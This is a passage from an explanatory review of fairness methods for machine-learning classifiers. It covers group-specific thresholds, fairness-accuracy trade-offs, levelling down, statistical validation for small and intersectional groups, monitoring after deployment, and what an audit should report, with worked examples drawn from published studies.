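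The 7% increase is measured relative to the violent crime that released defendants would otherwise commit, so it sounds larger than the same loss would in other units. The estimate also treats arrests as crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the estimated increase comes from errors in the labels. Cruz and Hardt did not use this dataset in their own work because other researchers had found measurement bias and other serious faults in it.

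Cruz and Hardt asked which method gives the best trade-off. They trained 1,000 models on each of five tasks from US census data, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows per task. Further tests, including one on a medical survey, brought the total to 11,000 models. Some were ordinary models, and others were trained with methods that alter the training data or process to make error rates more equal.

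Such methods are hard to compare fairly, since one may look better only because it started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt therefore reversed each model's fairness adjustment by choosing the group thresholds that made it as accurate as possible, a step they call "unprocessing". They picked the most accurate model on validation data and set group thresholds on its scores for each level of equalised odds. On test data, that model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals.

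This is good evidence that a team with tabular data should first build the most accurate model it can and then adjust thresholds. The other methods did not equalize performance with a smaller loss of accuracy, but this does not show that the loss is small. On three of the five tasks, the winning model's scores came from a fairness method whose constraint the researchers had undone, rather than from an ordinary model. They did not test images or text.

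The most encouraging results come from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four problems in which an organisation could help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach for 500 people at risk of returning to jail in a Kansas county
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
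- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador, from about 300,000
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their fundraising target.

The unadjusted models had large gaps in recall. In the Kansas data, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set group thresholds that equalised recall while keeping the number of places fixed, and then tested them on a later period. The recall gap between white and Black people almost disappeared. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four problems, or five people on the Kansas list of 500.

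None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence that the thresholds had little effect on precision. The small size of the changes is stronger evidence, and so is the use of later data, which made the test harder than a random split of old records would have.

In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024) tried to detect mental health conditions from recorded video interviews. They used Fairlearn to set separate thresholds for each group, aiming for equalised odds by gender, race, education or age. Error rates became more equal, but F1 fell by 0.06 on average.

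The study had only 73 participants, 22 of them without a condition, and each test fold held about 15 people. The researchers repeated the cross-validation 100 times, but this reused the same 73 people and did not enlarge the sample. They set the software to maximise accuracy but reported F1, so some of the loss may come from optimising the wrong measure.

In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025) used 62,243 admissions in Wales to predict which patients would stay at least four days. They chose a threshold for each ethnic group to even out false negative rates while keeping balanced accuracy high. The table shows how the range across ethnic groups changed, in percentage points.

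| Range across ethnic groups | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | −3.6 | +1.7 |
| False positive rate | +9.8 | −7.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | +5.6 | −1.8 |

Among women, the targeted gap narrowed while the other two widened. Among men, only the targeted gap widened. These changes are probably mostly noise. Women in the "Other" ethnic group made up 0.19% of the data, which implies about nine long stays in the test set. One more missed stay would raise their false negative rate by 11 points.

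### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about units, because the same loss of accuracy can seem negligible in one and serious in another. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and a rule that detains 300 people catches 120 of them. A more equal rule that also detains 300 catches 114. Precision falls by two percentage points, from 40% to 38%, but the number of violent crimes by released defendants rises from 80 to 86, an increase of 7.5%.

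The rest depends on the data. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, start from a fixed number of places, so that making groups more equal means taking places from some people and giving them to others. The cost is then the number of places that change hands times the average loss per swap. They varied one feature at a time in a dataset on income:

- A smaller difference in base rates lowered the cost.
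- A smaller disadvantaged group lowered it too, because fewer places had to move.
- Making the data noisier for everyone lowered it, since a model that ranks people badly has less to lose from a swap.
- Making the data noisier only for the disadvantaged group raised it, especially when recall had to be equal.

The loss also depends on which measure is equalised. Across six datasets, equalising recall reduced precision by 0 to 1.4 percentage points, averaged over all possible numbers of places. Equalising the share of people selected reduced it by 0.1 to 6.9 points. Equalised odds is a stricter requirement than equal recall, so it is unsurprising that Jiang and colleagues found a larger loss than Rodolfa and colleagues.

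Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that they lost little accuracy because they selected so few people. Near the top of the ranking, true positives are plentiful just above and just below the threshold, so a small shift in the threshold is enough to equalise recall. Goethals and colleagues agree only in part. They found a negligible loss at very low selection rates only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough. In four of their six datasets, the loss of precision was largest when few people were selected. A small programme therefore should not assume that it can equalise recall without losing precision.

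All these estimates also take the labels as correct, as Goethals and colleagues point out, so faulty records would distort them.

### When places are limited

A capacity limit can determine the threshold regardless of fairness. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) chose a shared threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the gap in recall between groups. If that threshold flagged more people than the organisation could handle, they raised it until the number was within capacity.

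When there was capacity for 25% of people, the capacity limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 configurations. This share was 98.7% with capacity for 10% of people and 42.1% with capacity for 40%. Whenever the limit determines the threshold, changing the weight on equality has no effect.

The 80.8% depends heavily on the weights the researchers chose. With a weight of 0.5 on missed cases, the limit determined the result only 32.2% of the time, and with a weight of 3 it always did. Their unconstrained rule could flag 99% of people, so it ran into the limit. The 9,000 configurations must include repeats, because three datasets, three models and 36 sets of weights make only 324 combinations.

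When the number of places is fixed and all groups share one threshold, the team can adjust that threshold only by raising it, which leaves places empty. On the COMPAS data, increasing the weight on equality narrowed the gap in recall from 0.195 to 0.164, but overall recall fell from 0.325 to 0.262. With separate thresholds, the team can still decide how to divide the places between groups, because the limit fixes only the total.

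Singh and colleagues report that equalised odds did no better than handing out places at random under the same limit. This result reflects how they built the comparison more than the effect of equalising error rates. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall within a fixed number of places and lost almost no precision.

In unusual cases, though, requiring exact equality can eliminate most of a classifier's benefit. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that the loss from imposing standard fairness definitions under a capacity limit has no upper bound, and proposes variants, including one of equal recall, for which the loss is bounded. In a hypothetical example, a programme has 100 places. The model perfectly identifies all 100 people in need in one group, but in another, the 100 people in need are among 10,000 who all have the same score. Giving every place to the first group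 helps 100 people in need. Equal recall requires giving about 99 places to the second group, and the programme then helps only about two people in need.

### The objection to levelling down

In the two-group table, equalising recall with the fewest errors lowers recall in the 40% group from 0.81 to 0.71. This reduction does not benefit the 10% group. If the 40% group had kept its threshold of 0.50, recall in the 10% group would still be 0.71, and there would be 221 errors instead of 232.

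Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is wrong to equalize performance by making it worse for one group without helping another, and that standard methods routinely do this. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The hospital can flag more Black patients with borderline scores, which finds more cancers but also leads to some needless scans. At some point, flagging more patients would do more harm than good. If a gap in recall still remains, the only way left to close it is to stop flagging some white patients, whose cancers then go undetected without any benefit to Black patients.

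Software lowers the better group's result as well as raising the worse group's because it looks for the most accurate way to make the two equal. Changing borderline cases reduces accuracy least, and both groups have them, so the most accurate solution changes some in each. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example with slightly more flexible models, the higher result fell and the lower one rose under all three of the constraints they tried. A report that gives only the gap leaves out this loss, so a team should publish each group's result before and after.

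One reply is that equality matters in itself. Philosophers such as Larry Temkin and Derek Parfit have debated whether it is in any way better for the well-off to lose something when nobody gains. Someone who thinks it is can still believe that other things matter more, as they surely do when a cancer is missed. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that taking care away from one group to equalize a statistic could make people resent the group the change was meant to help. They conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice.

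That conclusion is convincing for medicine and other services but weaker for penalties, where a "better" result for the system may burden the group. If tax inspectors catch 80% of the fraud in one group and 50% in another, catching less in the first group would lose the treasury money, but people could reasonably object to a system that punishes one group's offenders so much more reliably.

Another reply to the objection is that equalizing performance can move errors between groups instead of adding to them. When the number of places is fixed, a place that one group loses goes to someone in another group. Goethals and colleagues show that making the lowest group's recall as high as possible then gives every group equal recall. As long as any group is ahead, moving a place from it to the group with the lowest recall raises the minimum. Leaving places empty would be wasteful in that setting.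 The objection is therefore strongest where places are not scarce, as with software that screens every scan anyway.

### Raising the worst group's result

The usual alternative to narrowing gaps between groups is to improve the result for the worst-off group. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) does this by minimising the largest error rate of any group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) argues that this is better than equalising error rates. Suppose the best equal solution gives every group an error rate of 20%. Minimising the largest error rate cannot leave any group above 20%, so no group does worse and some may do better. Where several solutions tie, the paper recommends improving the second-worst group next, and so on.

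If the objective is recall, it needs a capacity limit or a minimum precision, just as in a search for the smallest spread. The overall error rate can hide a failure to find a group's rare positives, so Delaney and colleagues use the lower of accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases. If one group's cases are very hard to predict, the search may greatly reduce performance in other groups for a tiny gain in that one. Diana and colleagues let the user relax the target to limit that loss.

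Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum standard that every group must meet, such as a recall of at least 0.70, and then make accuracy as high as possible. In the two-group table, this would leave the 40% group's threshold unchanged and lower the 10% group's. The urinary infection study used a standard of this kind. A minimum is easier to explain than a minimax objective, and doctors or managers can debate what the number should be. Groups can still differ above the minimum, so a team that values equality for its own sake will have to accept that gap or limit it separately.

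Neither approach protects people who fare badly within a group that does well on average. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that these may be the people who fare worst of all. Suppose recall is 0.85 for women overall but 0.40 for women over 80, and 0.75 for men of every age. A method that tries to improve results for the sex with the lower recall will focus on men and leave recall for women over 80 at 0.40.

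## Checking the chosen thresholds on new data and in use

Thresholds tend to look better on the data used to choose them than on other data, because a search over many combinations favours those that happen to suit that sample. A team therefore has to test its thresholds on data from people who were not in that sample, and keep checking them once the system is running.

### The testing procedure

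1. Divide the labelled data into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of one person's records in the same set. If the system will make predictions about the future, the test set should come from a later period.
2. Train the model on the training set and choose the thresholds on the validation set.
3. Freeze the thresholds.
4. Apply them to the test set once. A team that changes its thresholds after seeing the results needs a new test set.
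5. For each group, report the four counts in the confusion matrix, every measure calculated from them, and a 95% interval for each measure and for the gaps between groups.

*Fairness Theatre* had enough data to do this comfortably. The researchers used about half of 168,550 student records for training, a quarter for setting up each method and the last quarter for testing.

With a smaller dataset, a team can use out-of-fold predictions instead. It divides the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and scores the fifth, then repeats this until every person has a score from a model trained without their data. The team still needs separate data to test the thresholds it chooses using those scores.

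Bootstrapping is the usual way to get the intervals. The team draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a sample of the original size, and recalculates every measure. It does this 1,000 times or more and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each measure. These ranges show how uncertain the measures are for the frozen thresholds. To see how much the thresholds might have varied, the team would also have to choose them again on resampled validation data.

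### Recall with 13 positive cases

The ankle study by Hwang and colleagues, described earlier, included 13 women who reinjured an ankle. With one threshold for everyone, the model identified 8 of them, a recall of 0.615. The standard error is √(0.615 × 0.385 / 13) = 0.135, so the simplest 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.35 to 0.88. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 0.36 to 0.82. The model might therefore find anywhere from about a third to about four fifths of future reinjuries among women.

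The model identified 26 of the 28 men who had a reinjury, and the Wilson interval for their recall is 0.77 to 0.98. The men's and women's intervals overlap slightly, but an interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 0.05 to 0.58 and so excludes zero. Recall was probably lower for women, but how much lower is very uncertain.

If recall is about 0.70, a group needs roughly 80 positive cases for an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and 320 for plus or minus 5. At a base rate of 10%, 320 positive cases require 3,200 people from that group in the test set alone.

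An absolute gap between groups can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction push it up. Hwang and colleagues used an absolute gap as their summary measure. Its interval still excluded zero with separate thresholds, but this is not evidence of a remaining difference. Signed differences, such as men's recall minus women's, avoid this problem.

### Some spread is normal

Lum and colleagues showed that sampling noise also makes measured performance vary between groups whose true performance is identical. The variation expected from noise alone is a useful benchmark for the earlier search in the three-group example, which found thresholds with a standard deviation of recall of only 0.009.

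Suppose those thresholds give every group a true recall of 0.80. The groups have 400, 80 and 50 positive cases, so the sampling variances of their recalls are 0.0004, 0.0020 and 0.0032. On new data with the same numbers of positive cases, the expected between-group variance is two-thirds of the mean of these (because V divides by K rather than K − 1), or about 0.0012. The standard deviation would typically be around 0.035, four times the value from the search. A team that saw this increase might think its thresholds had failed, when it had only expected too small a standard deviation.

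To find the benchmark for any set of groups, the team can shuffle the group labels among the truly positive cases in the test set, leaving each case's decision unchanged, and recalculate the variance of recall. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much variance chance alone produces. If the observed variance is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, the data don't show that recall differs between groups.

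They don't show that recall is equal either. To support a claim that recall in two groups differs by less than 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −5 and +5. At a recall of 0.80, this requires about 490 positive cases in each group, even if the observed gap is exactly zero.

### Overfitting in small groups

If a group has few positive cases, moving one or two of them across the threshold noticeably changes the group's F1. A plot of F1 against the threshold is then jagged, and its highest point may be due more to chance than to the scores. A large group has a smoother curve, so its peak is more likely to be at nearly the same threshold in new data.

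This is probably why separate thresholds made predictions worse for small groups of hospital patients in Afrose and colleagues' study. Some of these groups had only a couple of hundred patients in the validation set. About 13.5% of patients in the training data died in hospital, and at that rate 200 patients would include 27 deaths. The model already performed poorly for patients under 30, with a precision of 0.09 compared with 0.40 for all patients, and a threshold tuned on so few deaths could not fix that.

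How thresholds are validated matters more as groups get smaller. Hwang and colleagues had only 96 people, so they split them into five parts and set the thresholds for each part using out-of-fold scores from the other four. They repeated this with five different splits and gave each person the majority decision.

The 25 shared thresholds this produced for their main model had a median of 0.368, and the middle half lay between 0.349 and 0.406. For another model, LightGBM, the middle half ranged from 0.361 to 0.581, which is wide for one quantity estimated from overlapping samples of the same 96 people. Thresholds set on men or women alone would probably vary more. A clinic would also have to pick a single threshold for each sex, whereas the published results come from a vote among five.

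Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, trained language models to detect stigmatising wording in 754 hospital notes, roughly half of them about patients whose gender identity falls outside or goes beyond the conventional male and female categories. They took a riskier approach to setting thresholds, choosing one for each patient group from the models' scores on the training notes, without a validation set or cross-validation.

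A large model trained on about 600 notes can come close to memorising them. Its scores for those notes are then much more clear-cut than its scores for new ones, so the training notes reveal little about where the difficult cases will fall. The thresholds may be poor as a result, but the test of them was still fair in one respect, because Xue and colleagues froze them before applying them to 151 held-out notes. (They split the data by note rather than by patient, so some patients may have had notes in both sets.)

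For their best model, the gap in false positive rates fell from 15.8 percentage points to 6.7. The published rates imply these counts:

| Notes about | Notes without stigmatising language | False positives at 0.5 | False positives at new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-expansive patients | 27 | 7 (25.9%) | 5 (18.5%) |
| Other patients | 59 | 6 (10.2%) | 7 (11.9%) |

The whole improvement comes from two fewer false positives in one group and one more in the other. Xue and colleagues warn that a single prediction can affect their estimates.

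They also report that the gap in recall fell from 7.2 points to almost zero, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. Fewer false positives for gender-expansive patients means a higher threshold for them, so their recall of 0.78 could only have stayed the same or fallen. By the same logic, the other group's recall of 0.85 could only have stayed the same or risen. The gap cannot have narrowed unless the scores changed. Publishing the four counts for each group would have made the discrepancy easy to spot.

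### What to do about small groups

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum size below which a group does not get its own threshold. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, excluded groups with fewer than 25 test cases from the comparisons. That minimum is low, since 25 people at a base rate of 20% include only 5 positives. For recall, a minimum number of positive cases makes more sense.

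The team also needs a rule for groups below the minimum, and the safest default is to use the shared threshold. One method in *Fairness Theatre* instead classified every student in a group of fewer than 20 as negative, which meant predicting that none of them would complete their programme.

A gentler remedy is to pull a small group's threshold towards the shared one:

threshold used = w × (group's own threshold) + (1 − w) × (shared threshold), with w = n / (n + k)

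Here n is the group's number of positive validation cases, and a larger k keeps the group's threshold closer to the shared one. Suppose the shared threshold is 0.50, the group's own optimum is 0.30 and k is 50. With 20 positive cases the group's threshold is 0.44, and with 500 it is 0.32. The team can use cross-validation to choose the k that works best on the held-out folds.

This protects a small group from an extreme threshold that arises by chance, but it also leaves the group with little correction even if it needs one. Collecting more cases is the only remedy that avoids this drawback.

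Statistical tests can also adapt to group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare the share of positive decisions in one group with the share among everyone else. If there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions both inside and outside the group, they use a Wald test, which assumes that the estimated difference follows a normal curve. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, updates on the counts, draws many plausible values of the difference and takes the middle 95%. If zero is outside that interval, they count the difference as a disparity. To test recall, a team can do the same with only the truly positive cases.

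The switch matters because standard intervals can be far too narrow for tiny groups. In one census dataset, a test split contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other", and neither received a positive prediction. The Wald interval for their disadvantage ran from −0.204 to −0.192. Bootstrapping gave the same interval, because resampling two negative decisions can only produce negative decisions. The Bayesian interval was much wider, from −0.19 to 0.49. A team that reports bootstrap intervals should therefore replace them wherever a group's recall is close to 0 or 1 and is estimated from only a few cases.

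Some groups are too small for the test to detect any disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of people get a negative decision, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 members, even if all of them get negative decisions. This is because without discrimination, the probability that 35 people would all get negative decisions is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%.

A test like this is better than treating every gap above 10 points as unfair, but it does not show whether a gap matters. In a very large group, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 18 independent groups and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 60%, so the team should correct for the number of tests.

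### Harm to intersectional groups

Equal results by sex and by age can hide large differences between intersectional groups. Suppose recall is 0.60 for older women and younger men, and 0.80 for younger women and older men. If the four groups each have the same number of positive cases, recall is 0.70 for women, men, older people and younger people.

Tomar measured how often an improvement on one characteristic comes with this kind of hidden harm. The audit used US census data for four tasks, such as predicting income, and compared an ordinary model with four ways of making it fairer, including threshold optimisation for equalised odds. Where a method had narrowed a gap by race or by sex by at least 1 percentage point, Tomar checked the groups defined by both race and sex. Tomar counted a case as a hidden regression if the gap between those groups widened by at least 1 point, or if accuracy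 in the worst of them fell by at least half a point.

With threshold optimisation, this happened in 94% of cases, but two runs of the ordinary model with different random seeds, and therefore somewhat different samples, also produced a hidden regression in 55% of comparable cases. Most of the threshold-optimised versions had also lost too much accuracy for anyone to choose them. Only 1.7% were within 1 point of the ordinary model's accuracy, and among those the rate was 62%, with an interval of 54% to 70% that includes the 55% baseline.

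On average, threshold optimisation reduced accuracy in the worst-off race-by-sex group by 13.3 percentage points, but reduced balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. The losses differ because the ordinary model used its default threshold, which suits plain accuracy, while the threshold optimiser maximised balanced accuracy subject to equalised odds.

An invented group of 1,000 people with 200 positives shows how this works:

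| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
| New threshold | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.742 | 0.745 |

The new threshold finds 30 more positives but wrongly flags 168 more negatives. Accuracy counts every person equally, so it falls by 13.8 points. Balanced accuracy gives the 200 positives as much weight as the 800 negatives, so the gain in recall offsets most of the loss. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore reflects a change in which errors the system makes, rather than a loss of ability to tell positives from negatives. Whether that change is harmless depends on how the flags are used. If a flag leads to a penalty, 168 more people would be wrongly penalized.

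The whole population also lost 13.3 points of accuracy. It lost 5.7 points of balanced accuracy, more than the worst-off group did, so the harm did not fall mainly on one group. Tomar concludes that this is levelling down. The thresholds did narrow the gap in error rates between race-by-sex groups by 8.7 points.

One effect did exceed the variation between reruns. Where accuracy in the worst-off group had fallen, a different group was now the worst off in 73% of cases, compared with 58% between reruns of the ordinary model. Even when the average loss is spread evenly across groups, a different group can become the worst off.

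These results probably miss some of the harm. The minimum of 25 cases excluded about 6 of the 18 possible race-by-sex groups from each comparison, and thresholds and error rates are hardest to get right for those groups.

### Corrections that favoured the wrong group

*Fairness Theatre* shows why a test has to count changed decisions as well as gaps between groups. The researchers built their own copy of a college's prediction system, adapted six published methods to adjust its output, and ran each one separately for age, gender and residency. A positive classification in this system predicts success, so a false positive is a struggling student missing from the advisers' list.

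| Method | What it does | Predictions changed: age, gender, residency (of 42,138) |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes one shared threshold | 1,189, 942, 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Refits the scores for each group | 23, 0, 0 |
| Reject option | Relabels borderline cases according to group | 1,693, 1,688, 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Flips predictions that contribute most to a gap | 0, 4,842, 76 |
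| Bias mitigation | Replaces predictions that seem to depend on group | 86, 0, 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a threshold for each group so that about half are positive | 14,326, 14,329, 15,485 |

The reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap between international and domestic students. Both methods depend on which group is labeled disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions gave that label to the smallest group. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The reject option increased this gap from 16 to 21 percentage points.

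Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Their false positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.77, which implies that roughly 580 more struggling international students were left off advisers' lists. Calling these students "favoured" is only partly right, because being predicted to succeed meant they got less help.

When the researchers instead treated the group with the lower rate of positive predictions as disadvantaged, the reject option narrowed the gap to 9 points, partly by raising the false positive rate for domestic students from 0.44 to 0.50. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because the researchers' version could correct only a minority group.

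The results by gender show the problems that can arise when a group is very small. The test data included 42 students in the "unknown" gender category, which combined non-binary students with those who had not answered. Only 18 of them completed their programmes. The reject option raised recall in this group from 0.667 to 0.722 by correctly identifying one more student who completed, but it also caused the system to miss three more struggling students.

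Modification with bias scores had to bring recall within 5 points across the gender groups. Women and men already differed by only 3.5 points, so the unknown-gender group probably broke the limit. To meet it, the method changed 4,842 predictions. Recall rose to almost 1 for everyone, but the false positive rate rose from 0.56 to 0.84 for women and from 0.41 to 0.73 for men. Most struggling students of either sex would then have gone unnoticed, apparently to satisfy the limit for a group of a few dozen people. Either a minimum group size or a ceiling on the false positive rate would have prevented this.

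Group-balanced conformal prediction made the rates of positive predictions nearly equal by putting about half of all students on the advisers' list. Recall dropped to between 0.50 and 0.64 in the larger groups.

The study's title names this pattern, in which the measures on a dashboard converge while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. Some of the failures came from the researchers' own adaptations, such as the smallest-group rule and the 50% target, and other versions might do better. But a college that bought or wrote similar software could easily make the same choices, and a dashboard showing only the targeted gap would not reveal them.

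### What changes after launch

Thresholds that pass every test can stop working when the people or the scores change. The effect depends on the kind of change:

| Change in one group | Recall and false positive rate | Precision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer positives, but positives and negatives score as before | Same | Falls | Adjust the scores for the new base rate; leave equal-recall thresholds alone |
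| Everyone scores lower by the same amount | Both fall | Usually rises | Recalibrate the scores or lower the threshold |
| More borderline people, scores still calibrated | Either can change | Can change | Keep thresholds based on costs; retune those meant to equalise error rates |
| The model ranks people less well | Recall falls, the false positive rate rises, or both | Usually falls | Retrain the model |

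Base rates can differ a lot even between neighbouring datasets. In *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, Wu, Duan and Luo (2026) predicted which distance-learning students would withdraw, using data from the first four weeks of each course. They tested the model on course runs left out of training. In the training data, 31.9% of students withdrew, compared with 26.2% in the test data. Precision also varied depending on which course runs the researchers held out.

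Suppose recall is 0.80 and the false positive rate is 0.10 in both sets. The drop in withdrawals alone would reduce precision from 0.79 to 0.74. If withdrawals fell in only one group, the groups would develop a 5-point difference in precision even though recall and the false positive rate had not changed.

Calibrated scores would also become too high. To correct them, the team converts each score to odds, multiplies by the ratio of the new odds of a positive to the old (here 0.355 / 0.469 = 0.76), and converts the result back to a probability. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.43. If the relative harm of the two kinds of error implies a threshold of 0.50, the matching threshold on the uncorrected scores is 0.57.

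Some organisations flag a fixed share of people, such as the highest-scoring 10%, instead of using a fixed threshold. Wu and colleagues compared both approaches and found that differences in alert rates between groups, especially by disability, depended on which one they used. A fixed share keeps the workload steady, but it makes whether a person is flagged depend on other people's scores. If a new form raises one group's scores, some people in other groups will no longer be flagged, although nothing about them has changed.

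### When to retune

Outcomes often take months or years to arrive, so for early warning the team can compare each group's scores and share of positive classifications with those in the test data every month. A sudden jump usually has a traceable cause, such as a new scanner or an update from the vendor, so the team needs to investigate before it considers moving the threshold.

There is little published evidence on how often to retune, but three rules seem sensible.

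- Repeat the full test before any planned change to the model, the input data or the definition of a positive case goes live.
- Between such changes, retune when the interval for a gap lies entirely outside the limit the team set, or when a group falls clearly below one of its floors.
- Use new validation data to retune and different new data to test the result.

A team that reacts to every bad month will mostly be reacting to random variation. Tomar found that rerunning a complete audit with a different seed and sample changed the recommended method in 54% of comparisons, even when every group label was available. If the smallest group has 20 positive cases a month, it takes about two years to collect the 490 needed to confirm that its recall is within 5 points of another group's. Until then, the team can pool several months of data and report a wide interval.

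The system can also distort its own monitoring data. If staff investigate only the people it flags, they cannot measure recall, because they never learn which unflagged people it should have flagged, just as a lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. Checking a small random sample of unflagged people in each group solves this. Where a flag leads to help, a correct prediction can be recorded as wrong, as when a student who was going to drop out gets support and graduates. *Fairness Theatre* could not correct for this, because the college had no record of who had received help. A team should record who was helped from the first day. Otherwise, it may raise the threshold for the group that benefits most from the help.

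### What to record for an auditor

An auditor who sees only the final gap cannot tell whether it is good, lucky or the best of 500 attempts. Tomar proposes nine items that every fairness audit should report. For thresholds, they amount to the following:

- every method and set of thresholds the team considered, and which of them gave identical decisions
- the rule for choosing between them, including the accuracy limit and how the team broke ties
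- how much the result changes when the team repeats the whole process with another seed
- how many people have no group label, and whether labels are missing more often in some groups
- gaps between intersectional groups, next to the gaps for each single characteristic
- accuracy in the worst-off group, next to accuracy for everyone
- which group is worst off, and how often that changes between reruns.

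A team should also report the thresholds, the dates each set was in use, the version of the model, the minimum group size, and each group's counts before and after the change. An outsider can use the counts to calculate every measure in this field, including those the team did not choose.

Most of this takes little effort. Tomar points out that the nine items require no new demographic data, and that the main extra work is one rerun and a breakdown by intersectional group. Nobody has yet tested whether the list helps the regulators and buyers who would have to read it.
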